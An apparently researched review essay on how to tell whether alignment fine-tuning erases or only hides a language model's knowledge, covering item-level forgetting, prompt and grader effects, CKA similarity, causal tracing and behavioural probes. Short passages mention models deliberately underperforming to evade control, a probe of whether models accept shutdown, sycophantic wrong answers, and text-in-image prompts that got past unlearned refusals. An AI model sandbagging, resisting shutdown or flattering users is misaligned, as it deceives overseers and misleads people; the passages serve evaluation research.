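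Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still guess it. If it guesses correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, it will seem to have forgotten something it never knew. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. For every lucky guess, such a model makes k − 1 wrong ones on average. If a is its accuracy, wrong answers make up 1 − a of the test and lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). They then multiply the lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

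guessing term = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

Here a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after fine-tuning. Adjusted forgetting is item-level forgetting minus the guessing term, with negative results set to zero. The same term is subtracted from backward transfer.

A model might score 80% on a test with four options per question before fine-tuning and 78% after, having lost 12% of the items and gained 10%. It was wrong on 20% of the test beforehand, so lucky guesses made up about another 6.7%. Multiplying that by the 22% of answers that are wrong afterwards gives a guessing term of about 1.5%. Subtracting this from the 12% lost gives adjusted forgetting of about 10.5%, even though average accuracy fell by only 2 points. A paired significance test could check whether the 2-point fall is more than noise, but it would not reveal the losses that the gains cancelled.

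The correction is probably too small. It assumes that after fine-tuning, the model is as likely to miss a question it had guessed correctly as any other question, which is 22% in this example. But the model will often still be guessing at that question, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If it is still guessing at all of those questions, chance explains 5% of the items instead of 1.5%, and adjusted forgetting is 7%, still more than three times the fall in the average.

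Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one. They ran each test at least three times, with some randomness in the answers, and counted a change only when pairs of runs agreed both before and after training. The two measures correlated closely across the benchmarks, so using one instead of the other makes little difference to which subjects appear to suffer most. But the correlation doesn't show that the measured amounts of change are right.

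The results for Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, give a rough idea of the remaining noise. They believe reinforcement learning left this model largely unchanged, yet after the correction it had lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%. Weaker models guess more often, so their noise could be larger, but losses of 10% are unlikely to be noise alone.

### What released models lost

The study covers nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks, such as individual MMLU subjects. Each pair is a released model and the earlier version it came from. The table gives adjusted figures for whole models. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

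| Kind of training | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining on mathematics (one model) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning of general models | 6.7–10.8% | 8.2–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of base models, without one outlier | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, small datasets | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
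| The same, large datasets | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low and one between 10% and 20% moderate. By that standard, most of these models lost little, and less than earlier laboratory studies of repeated training had suggested. Larger models generally lost somewhat less. Among the general Qwen2.5 models, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 8.5% of items after instruction tuning, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.7%.

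Results vary most after reasoning training on large datasets. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of items and gained 4.2%, a net loss large enough to show in any average score. Models trained on a broad mixture of subjects tended to lose less than those trained only on mathematics or code.

Reasoning models trained with supervised learning and those trained with reinforcement learning showed no systematic difference in forgetting. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning preserved old skills better. But those experiments held the starting model and the new task fixed, while the released reasoning models also differ in starting point, data and amount of training. Any of these differences could hide an effect of the training method.

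Averaging old and new parameters was the best remedy Lin and colleagues found for the alignment tax, but it was not reliable here either. It helped slightly with OpenThinker-7B, whose training had changed the parameters by only 1.8% of their overall size. With OpenThinker3-7B, whose training had changed them by about 20%, the averaged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

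The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to the worked example. It lost 10.8% of items and gained 11.4%, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would see a rise of about half a point. The losses and gains fell in different subjects.

| Subject group, Llama 3.1 8B | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
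| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Language | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| History, law and other liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Common sense | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics, written answers | 1.6% | 11.8% |

Culture and general knowledge also suffered most in many of the other instruction-tuned and reasoning models. This doesn't show that alignment fine-tuning trades facts for reasoning, because the group names describe their tasks poorly. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "General knowledge" includes two MMLU subjects, but also counting objects and answering questions about a story, so a model could lose points in it by miscounting.

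The liberal arts group contains far more factual questions, on subjects such as history, geography and law, and Llama gained slightly more than it lost in that group. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests that showed similar patterns of forgetting, which may exaggerate the differences between groups. The results are good evidence that losses can be concentrated in a few tasks, but weaker evidence of a general loss of factual knowledge.

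A loss can also be small because the model had few correct answers to lose. The base version of Llama got only 3.7% of the written mathematics problems right, so a loss of 1.6% of all the problems is nearly half of its correct answers, though some of that is probably random variation between attempts. A reader who compared only the percentages in the table would think written mathematics was the best-preserved subject.

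These comparisons measure the effects of whole training recipes. None isolates refusal training, because the developers of general models usually mix it with other training. Harmon and colleagues also left their safety tests out of every comparison with a base model. A base model needs worked examples in the prompt to produce usable answers, and examples of safe or truthful answers would have shown it how to behave.

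### Abilities outside the usual tests

Counting individual items doesn't help if the benchmark has no questions about what the model lost. Thede and colleagues designed CapTrack to cover more of a model's behaviour, combining 28 existing benchmarks and adding variations such as rephrased questions. They divide the results into three groups:

- What a model *can* do when well prompted, including recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
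- What it *will* do by default, such as refusing a request or giving a long answer.
- *How* reliably it executes instructions, for example by producing a valid file format or keeping to something it agreed earlier in a conversation.

Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, looked undamaged on two common benchmarks after further training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Each change is a percentage of the original model's score.

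A developer who relied on the two common benchmarks would have missed this. The multilingual tests consist of mathematics problems in ten languages and questions about a supplied passage in six, so they show a loss of ability in those languages more than a loss of stored facts. CapTrack did not test for a similar gap in safety-relevant knowledge, which could be serious if a model still recognised a disguised request for a poison in English but not in Swahili.

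As with the Qwen model, other models whose overall average had hardly changed often showed substantial losses in a particular group. Thede and colleagues also calculated how changes in one ability correlated with changes in another, across models and kinds of training. The median correlation was 0.21 in absolute value, and two-thirds of the pairs were below 0.3. Measurement noise also lowers correlations, so the underlying abilities may be more closely linked than this. Even so, a stable score on one of these tests is weak evidence that scores on most of the others are stable.

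Thede and colleagues' averages also need care, because they combine abilities with habits such as how long and detailed answers are. In a comparison that matched the amount and mix of data, the learning rate and the batch size, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average and DPO lowered them by 2.71%. The 12.66% drop is therefore not a measure of lost knowledge alone. In the main legal experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' scores for answer length and detail by 35.8%, and their scores for knowledge and basic skills by 4.3%. For the Gemma models, the drops were 39.3% and 11.3%, while the Qwen models' knowledge was stable. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers may be an improvement in some uses.

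In the main experiments, DPO raised scores on a legal benchmark by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, compared with 2.3% for supervised fine-tuning, so weaker learning alone does not explain why DPO caused less damage. But Llama's average score fell by 7% in Kim and colleagues' full run on harmlessness preferences, which also used DPO.

Percentage changes also make stronger models look more stable than weaker ones that lose the same number of correct answers. A fall of 4 points is 5% of a score of 80 but 10% of a score of 40.

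The distinction between what a model can do and what it will do is also hard to apply. No fixed prompt is ideal for every model, so a fall in a "can do" score may only mean that the prompt no longer suits the model, in which case the benchmark overstates the loss.

### How the prompt changes the result

Harmon and colleagues warn that a model may still have the knowledge needed for an item that is counted as lost. They found this in models that had received extra pretraining on code. These models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when tested with an ordinary chat prompt and no examples, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples that showed the expected format. Without the examples, a model might put its answer to a question about a US president inside computer code, where the marking program couldn't find it.

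Other models had similar problems. When the options were numbers, some models trained on code answered with the number instead of the option's letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the outlier omitted from the table of training stages, lost 21.4% of items, largely because it didn't follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to find the answers, the most extreme losses shrank but the overall pattern remained, so faulty marking explains some of those losses but not all of the forgetting.

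Even a careful comparison of a base model with its tuned version can change both the prompt and the model. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples, and told tuned models to reason step by step without examples. On MMLU, the base models' examples included no reasoning. Some of the tuned models' gains in mathematics may therefore come from the instruction to reason step by step.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of a prompt can be. It compares base and instruction-tuned models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem and received credit if any was right. The table shows the tuned model's score on GSM8K minus the base model's, in percentage points.

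| Model | No examples in the prompt | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 |

When tested only with a prompt that has no examples, four of these models appear to have lost much of their grade-school mathematics ability through instruction tuning. With eight examples in the prompt, most of the apparent loss disappears, and two of the four score higher than their base versions. The tuned Llama3-70B rises from 58.2% without examples to 91.5% with eight. Eight worked problems can't teach a model arithmetic that it has lost, so it must already have been able to solve most of the problems it missed without them.

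Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models are often stronger than people assume, but their comparison favours the base models. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different token, so the attempts varied. The tuned models' attempts had so little randomness that many were probably almost identical. Variety is a considerable advantage when one success in 20 is enough. The tuned models also had to put their answers in JSON, a strict data format, while a small helper model picked out the base models' answers from ordinary text. The difference between base and tuned models therefore can't be used to measure what tuning did. The effect of the examples on a single tuned model is more trustworthy.

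A smaller change in wording had a similar effect on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. The tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 22 points below the base version when asked for an answer directly, but nearly 3 points above it when told to think step by step. The base model's score is the same in both comparisons, so the whole 25-point difference came from how Munjal and colleagues prompted the tuned model.

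Scores also depend on the grading program. On Math-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with a standard grader but only 0.8 points below with another, Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the two graders differed on which version was better, though only by a fraction of a point. Neither grader is reliable. Math-Verify marked a correct answer of one quarter wrong because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and both graders marked a plain "C" wrong because the answer key had it in brackets.

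Alignment fine-tuning changes the features of answers that these prompts and graders depend on, such as length and whether an answer begins with a letter or an explanation. Even if the old and new models get the same prompt, it may suit one better than the other. Giving each model its own best prompt is fairer for measuring knowledge, but it hides changes that ordinary users would notice. A developer who wants to measure both knowledge and those changes has to run both tests.

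### When a benchmark is the right tool

Benchmarks work best for skills that people will use in much the same form as the test. If a company needs a model to solve school mathematics problems and return the answers as JSON, a lower score on a test of that task is a real loss to the company, regardless of what knowledge the model retains. The average score is a reasonable summary here because the problems are interchangeable. Benchmarks are also an easy way to find severe damage, as with OpenMath2.

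For factual knowledge, a list of the questions whose answers changed is much more useful than the average score. A developer worried about a model's ability to recognise poisons should write enough questions about poisons to make a separate test, and save the model's answer to each one before and after fine-tuning. Written answers are better evidence than multiple choice because a model is unlikely to name methanol's effect on the optic nerve by chance.

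Low scores on benchmarks of hazardous knowledge are only weak evidence that unlearning has worked. The developer can retest the questions the model stopped answering correctly, using worked examples or a different format, and mark the answers by hand. If the model now answers correctly, it had not lost the facts. Otherwise, the facts may be erased or only hidden.

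## Does similarity of internal representations show that knowledge survived?

If a fine-tuned model's activations on a set of prompts are nearly the same as the reference model's, this suggests that its knowledge survived, but not reliably. The comparison is useful because a model's answers often can't show whether a missing fact is erased or only hidden. It also needs no questions or answer key, and answer formatting doesn't affect it. However, it usually reduces thousands of activations to one number, which can stay high when every answer changes and fall when the model has lost nothing.

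### From activations to a score

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. A researcher gives the same n prompts to both models and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of each prompt. Write X for the reference model's activations, with one row per prompt and one column per activation, and Y for the fine-tuned model's. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give the linear version, for columns that average zero, as

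CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same calculation is easier to follow in steps:

1. Subtract from each column its average over all the prompts. This is the centring, and it leaves only the differences between prompts.
2. For each model, take every pair of prompts, multiply their two rows activation by activation, and add up the products. This gives an n-by-n table of how alike the model's activations are for each pair.
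3. Multiply the two models' tables cell by cell and add up the results. The sum equals the top line of the formula.
4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

A score of 1 means the two tables are the same apart from overall scale. CKA compares relations between prompts, so it also works for models with different numbers of activations.

Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the similarity score. Neither does multiplying them all by one number or, because the activations are centred, adding the same amount to a given activation on every prompt. These changes do affect the model's later layers, whose parameters respond to particular directions and values. A rotation is harmless only if the later layers have changed to match it.

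### A perfect score and four changed answers

Suppose four prompts produce hidden states whose first coordinates are −2, −1, −2 and −1. The model gives answer A when that coordinate is negative and answer B otherwise, so it answers A every time. Fine-tuning then adds 3 to the coordinate on every prompt and changes nothing else. The coordinates become 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the model answers B every time.

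The average was −1.5 before and is 1.5 now. Subtracting the average leaves −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so CKA is 1 even though every answer has flipped. Without centring, the score for this one coordinate would be 0.64.

CKA can't show what the flip from A to B means. If A names methanol's hazard and B is a refusal, the model may still encode the fact but not output it. If A is "toxic" and B is "harmless", the model now gives dangerous advice. Researchers have found a shift in fine-tuned models that is common to all inputs, and CKA would presumably miss it.

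Directions in which the activations vary little also barely affect the CKA score. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) split the table of centred products into directions, each with a strength equal to the square of the activations' spread along it. A direction that disappears adds the square of its strength to the mismatch between the tables. Suppose a direction of strength 100 separates formal from casual prompts, and a direction of strength 1 separates poisons from safe substances. If fine-tuning completely removes only the second direction, CKA falls from 1 to 0.99995.

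The choice of prompts can also hide a loss. As with average KL divergence, a few prompts about poisons among a thousand will barely affect the score, so a developer has to know in advance to test that subject separately.

CKA scores can also easily be high for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Usama and Chang cite earlier work showing that CKA can approach its maximum when there are few inputs relative to the number of activations. With thousands of activations and a hundred prompts, even random rows are almost at right angles to one another, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, which makes them look similar. In Usama and Chang's own comparison, pairs of untrained language models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, while pairs of trained models averaged 0.612.

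### When the score and the answers disagree

Usama and Chang also compared 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Pairs of models had a CKA of 0.951 on questions they answered differently and 0.906 on questions they answered the same way. CKA was 0.959 when both models were wrong and 0.897 when both were right.

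Question difficulty may be part of the explanation, since hard questions raised CKA overall, though not in mathematics, and models are more likely to disagree about them. The figures also come from separately trained models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, so they are poor estimates of what alignment does. They still show that a CKA of 0.95 does not mean two models agree on the answers.

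In a closer case, *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to three models that accept both text and images. The training lowered the probability of harmful answers, raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and penalised KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. In one experiment, they trained the models on text alone and then tested them on harmful images.

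One of the models, LLaVA-1.5, gave harmful answers to 86% of the images before the training on text and to 1% afterward. Yet CKA between its old and new activations on harmful images was 0.95. The team suggest that training moved the point at which the model refuses, without much changing how it represents the image.

CKA was a poor measure of behaviour here, but it may have been a roughly accurate measure of knowledge. When the team wrote harmful requests as words inside a picture, LLaVA responded to 69% of them without refusing. A safety classifier flagged only 16% of its responses as unsafe. The true share of harmful answers probably lies between these figures, because the 69% includes nonsense responses and the classifier missed about half of the responses that human raters judged unsafe. Even the lower figure means that at least some of the knowledge survived.

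Another model in the study, InstructBLIP, is a counterexample to treating low similarity as a sign that knowledge is gone. Its representations changed earliest in the network and by the most, yet pictures of words got past its refusals 58% of the time, and the classifier flagged 19% of its responses. Its refusals were not clearly harder to get past than LLaVA's, even though its representations had changed much more.

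The team trained each of the three models once on text and once on images. In five of these six cases, lower CKA on the untrained kind of input went with refusals spreading more strongly to it. The exception was one of the two LLaVA cases. Similarity was therefore related to behaviour in most of the study, but not closely enough to infer one from the other.

Low CKA can also occur with almost no change in behaviour. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make small language models learn different things from the same children's stories. Yunis trained the first model normally, then trained each later one to predict the stories while keeping its middle layers' CKA with an earlier model low.

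The later models reached low CKA, but their outputs remained very similar to those of the earlier ones. Yunis inferred this mainly from the similarity of the models' gradients, which measure how each model's training loss would respond to small changes in its activations. Averaging the predictions of several such models also worked no better on simple encyclopedia articles than averaging those of ordinary models, with a loss of 7.69 compared with 7.68 for the ordinary models. If the models had learned different things, averaging their predictions should have lowered the loss. He concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted.

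Yunis trained these models from scratch with an explicit reward for low CKA, which no ordinary alignment method includes. His result shows that CKA can be low without a change in behaviour, but not that this is common. However, CKA can also fall harmlessly without such a reward. If a model has two directions of strength 1 and fine-tuning raises the strength of one to 10, CKA falls to 0.77, although the model can still distinguish everything it could before.

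### One score for losses and gains

CKA gives the same result whichever model comes first, so it cannot distinguish losing directions from gaining them. If a model has ten equally strong directions and fine-tuning removes one, CKA is 0.949. If a model has nine and fine-tuning adds a tenth, CKA is also 0.949, even though nothing was lost. LLaVA's score of 0.95 is compatible with either change.

Dolgova and colleagues built a measure that separates the two. For each of the strongest directions in a reference model, they find the best match in the other model and add a penalty if the match is poor, with stronger directions counting for more. This measures how much is missing from the other model, and swapping the two models measures how much is new. A shared direction that only becomes stronger adds no penalty, so the harmless change in the example above would not count as a loss.

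The experiment used image classifiers that had unlearned a fifth of their training data by eight different methods. The reference models were trained from scratch without that data, which is the ideal result of unlearning. Some methods left the classifier close to its original state, while others moved it far from that state without bringing it near the reference. Measuring only the distance from the original would have made the second group look like more thorough unlearning.

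Missing features reduced accuracy when the team froze the internal representations and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. The retrained reference reached 90.3% accuracy. An unlearned model with a small amount missing (0.050 on the team's scale) reached 89.7%, and one with more missing (0.160) reached 75.5%. For one of the methods, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed the features directly and measured the effect on accuracy.

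The same idea would suit alignment fine-tuning, with the model before fine-tuning as the reference, because a developer would mostly care about what is missing and could treat new features separately. But the measure still gives strong directions more weight, and it centres the activations. Dolgova and colleagues point out that even if the mismatch after centring is small, the representations may still differ in what centring removed. The measure would therefore miss the shift in the four-prompt example, and probably a narrow loss of knowledge about poisons too.

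### The case for measuring similarity

Despite these faults, similarity has tracked forgetting well in some experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on benchmarks and also compared the models' activations with the original model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task.

For models with similar accuracy on that task, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which had also caused more forgetting. Both figures use a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of paragraphs that are close neighbours in both models, so they aren't comparable with the 0.95 for LLaVA. They show that similarity can separate two training methods that differ greatly, but not whether it can rank ten models trained by the same method.

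*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) did test rankings. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with descriptions, so it can sort images into categories it never specifically trained on. Xia fine-tuned it 48 times on satellite images or photographs of pets, varying the learning rate, the random seed, and whether training updated the whole image encoder or only small added components (LoRA). Xia then measured retention, the percentage of CLIP's original accuracy that survived on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of images in 100 categories.

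Computing CKA with the original model required only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task. Its rank correlation with retention was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The size of the parameter change had a rank correlation of 0.84 with retention, ignoring the sign. On 48 further runs with pictures of textures and traffic signs, which Xia had held out to test the conclusions, the corresponding correlations were 0.95 and 0.88. CKA after the first of six passes through the data predicted final retention about as well as CKA at the end.

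The advantage over parameter change is less certain than it appears from those figures. The first 48 runs cover only 16 settings, each repeated with three seeds, and a resampling test over the settings did not find a clear difference between the two measures. Still, selecting runs by parameter change led to at least one bad choice. Among the texture runs with nearly the best accuracy on the new task, this method picked one that retained 23% when another retained 86%.

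The scores are harder to use than the ranking. The table shows the best setting for each combination of images and method, averaged over three seeds.

| Images and method | CKA | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, LoRA | 0.935 | 97.7% |
| Satellite, LoRA | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Textures, LoRA | 0.945 | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs, LoRA | 0.876 | 67.2% |
| Satellite, full | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Pets, full | 0.676 | 21.8% |
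| Textures, full | 0.743 | 21.4% |
| Traffic signs, full | 0.711 | 7.0% |

Here, even a CKA of 0.80 accompanied the loss of more than half of the original ability. The pet model with a CKA of 0.676 retained three times as much of that ability as the traffic-sign model with a higher CKA of 0.711. No fixed cut-off, such as 0.9, would mean the same thing in another model.

Xia's runs also ranged from almost complete retention to almost none, and a measure can rank such runs correctly while being too coarse to rank runs that differ less. The candidates that a developer compares after alignment fine-tuning are likely to be much closer together. Retention in Xia's runs also meant a broad ability to sort images, so ranking them correctly is weak evidence that a measure can show whether a language model has kept its knowledge of a few hundred poisons.

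### Looking for the facts themselves

The alternative is to choose some knowledge first and then compare how the two models handle it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with simple true or false statements. It compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version given only supervised fine-tuning and with the fully tuned Instruct version, and repeats the comparison on a Mistral model.

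Their method, a form of causal tracing, uses pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model judges whether a statement is true. The test then has three runs:

1. The model reads the true statement, and the researcher saves its hidden state at every layer and token.
2. The model reads the false statement, which gives a baseline.
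3. The model reads the false statement again, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with the one saved from the same place in the true statement.

If the replacement makes the model favour "true", that place carries information that affects the answer. Du and colleagues measured how much the model favoured "true" by the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to that of "false". They repeated the third run for every layer and token to produce a map, and averaged the maps over many pairs.

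The maps hardly differed between versions. Across seven sets of statements about cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish translations and facts taken from the fine-tuning data, the correlation between the base model's map and a tuned model's was between 0.979 and 0.998. The important positions were the subject tokens, the object tokens and the last token.

These correlations probably overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing the maps, the team set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest into ten steps. This left many matching zeros in both maps, which help raise the correlation. For one set of number comparisons, the maps still differed by half the full scale at a subject or object token.

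The test finds where the model carries information while it processes text, though Du and colleagues call these places "knowledge storage locations". The parameters that supply the information may be in earlier layers. The map also averages over 238 pairs of cities, so it would look much the same if the model had lost the facts about three of them. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning did not reorganise how the model handles simple facts, but weak evidence that any single fact survived.

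Du and colleagues then moved hidden states between models. Putting the base model's state into the tuned model almost always pushed the answer towards "true", as it should. Putting the tuned model's state into the base model often failed to do this. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the old representations of facts but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use. CKA could not have revealed this asymmetry, because its score is the same in both directions.

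In the successful direction, the hidden state came from the base model, which still encoded the fact. The success shows that the tuned model's later layers can use the fact if something supplies it, but not that the tuned model can still supply it. To show that, the researcher has to take the state from the tuned model itself, as in the three-run test, and look at the result for each fact separately.

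### Truth stays, refusal moves

Du and colleagues also compared two directions in the models' hidden states. One, the truthfulness direction, is the average state on true statements minus the average state on false ones. It was very similar in all three Llama versions. A simple classifier built from the base model's direction used the Instruct model's states to separate true statements from false ones about as well as a classifier built from the Instruct model's own direction. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points lower to 3.8 points higher across six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to a tuned model's states also changed the tuned model's answers almost exactly as effectively as adding its own direction.

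The refusal direction, calculated in a similar way from harmful and harmless requests, was very different in the base and tuned models. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's left it at 95%. Removing the supervised version's cut it to 36%, so part of the final refusal behaviour was apparently in place before the later stages of training.

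We would expect this pattern if alignment fine-tuning mainly taught these models to withhold answers, so it gives a developer some reason to suspect withholding when a tuned model stops answering harmful questions. But the truthfulness direction reflects a general ability to tell true statements from false ones. A model could keep that ability and still have lost the fact that methanol causes blindness.

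The same study gives a reason not to infer similar behaviour from similar components. Earlier work had identified "entropy neurons", which adjust how confident a model is without changing which token it favours. Tuned models differ from base models in confidence, and Du and colleagues expected these neurons to explain the difference. But the base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with nearly the same properties, so the change in confidence came from something else.

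### Do the parts that change most matter most?

All of these measures are based on the assumption that a large internal change is more likely to cause loss than a small one. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to classify sentiment, answer questions about a passage, or translate, and checked whether the layers that changed most were the ones the task depended on.

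They measured change in several ways, including how far each layer's attention had shifted between tokens. To measure importance, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if they corrupted each connection between its parts, and kept the 400 most important connections. Those 400 alone preserved at least 90% of the model's performance, and disrupting them did much more damage than disrupting 400 random ones.

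The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that changed most. Representations changed mainly in the last tenth of the network, whatever the task. A low similarity score in a late layer may therefore be weak evidence that the model has lost the parts it needs, and a small change in an important layer could do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

Li and colleagues found some support for this in their study of forgetting. Fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at another, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks depended on more of the same parts. When the team froze the shared parts and fine-tuned only the rest, the model kept some of the performance it would otherwise have lost. To predict loss, it therefore seems important to know whether training changes the parts that an old skill uses, as well as how much it changes the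 model overall.

A developer could apply this to safety-relevant knowledge by finding which parts of the reference model its answers about poisons depend on, then checking those parts after fine-tuning. The experiments covered ordinary language tasks in fairly small models, and the shared parts explained only some of the damage. It is also unclear whether a few hundred facts about poisons depend on parts distinct enough to find this way.

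## What do refusals, wrong answers and other behavioural probes prove?

The most direct way to find out whether a model still knows that methanol can cause blindness is to ask it. If it explains the danger correctly, it knows, but a refusal or wrong answer may have causes other than losing the fact, and one question can't distinguish them. A behavioural probe is a set of prompts designed to narrow down the possible causes for one piece of knowledge or one disposition.

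### How researchers build a probe

With a general benchmark, researchers ask a model many different questions, usually once each, and mark the answers right or wrong. With a probe, they ask about the same thing in several ways and sort the answers by type. For example, they might ask about methanol directly, describe a patient who has drunk windscreen-washer fluid, and ask which of two solvents is safer to keep near children. The model might identify the danger to sight, call methanol harmless, or refuse to answer. The last two responses would both score zero on a benchmark.

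*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes in unusual detail how its instrument was built. The instrument tests dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being shut down, but the same steps would work for facts. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions, and a language model turned each question into six differently worded prompts. The same language model then sorted the replies into fixed categories. For shutdown, these are accepting, accepting with conditions and refusing, and only accepting without conditions counts as aligned.

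Answers to the six wordings of a question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent evidence. Every model answered every prompt twice. Any difference between the two rounds is due to chance, and for one disposition it was typically about 3 percentage points. A third set, of 35 harmful requests, gave much less precise results. The smallest change it could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison, so a set that small could show "no change in refusals" even if refusals had changed substantially.

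### From "doesn't say it" to "doesn't know it"

A model's failure to give a fact shows that it doesn't know the fact only if three things are true:

1. The prompt reaches the knowledge. If it doesn't, the fact may be hidden.
2. The model tries to answer. If it doesn't, the fact may be withheld.
3. The scorer recognises the answer. If it doesn't, the model gave the fact and the marking missed it.

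Ordinary prompts often fail to reach what a model has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from Wikipedia.

Scorers also make mistakes. When Kaplan tested the scoring model on medical answers, it labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the answers that other researchers had deliberately made harmful. Some replies contain no answer to score. After the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B was fine-tuned on correct medical advice, at least one of its attempts on 30% of the prompts reached the token limit before giving an answer, which almost never happened with the original model. Kaplan counted these cases separately, whereas marking them wrong would have recorded a large loss of knowledge.

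A refusal is evidence of a model's unwillingness to answer, but very weak evidence of what it knows, since a model can refuse to discuss a poison it knows nothing about. A wrong answer is better evidence of ignorance because the model appears to have tried, but it may be sycophancy, as when a model agrees with a user that methanol is harmless. The model may also be underperforming on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but that as of January there was no evidence that they did it spontaneously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

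The pattern of a model's wrong answers can help explain them. If the model gives a different wrong answer each time a question is reworded, it is probably guessing. If it gives the same one every time, it either has learned something false or is consistently avoiding the truth. On a four-option test, a score far below 25% suggests avoidance. Guessing on 100 questions would produce about 25 correct answers, and a score of 10 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below that. To miss so many, the model would have to recognise many of the right answers. But a model that deliberately aimed for 25% would score about the same as one that was guessing.

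### Hazardous knowledge in two formats

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. Researchers usually count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model can't refuse and the scorer can't misread a reply.

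Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used both this format and open-ended requests to test an unlearning method. The method adjusts small components added to the last quarter of a model's layers so that the model predicts 800 passages of hazardous cybersecurity text badly. To protect legitimate knowledge, Ronchetti first ran 2,076 harmless questions on neighbouring topics through the model, found the directions along which its activations mostly lay, and blocked training changes along those directions.

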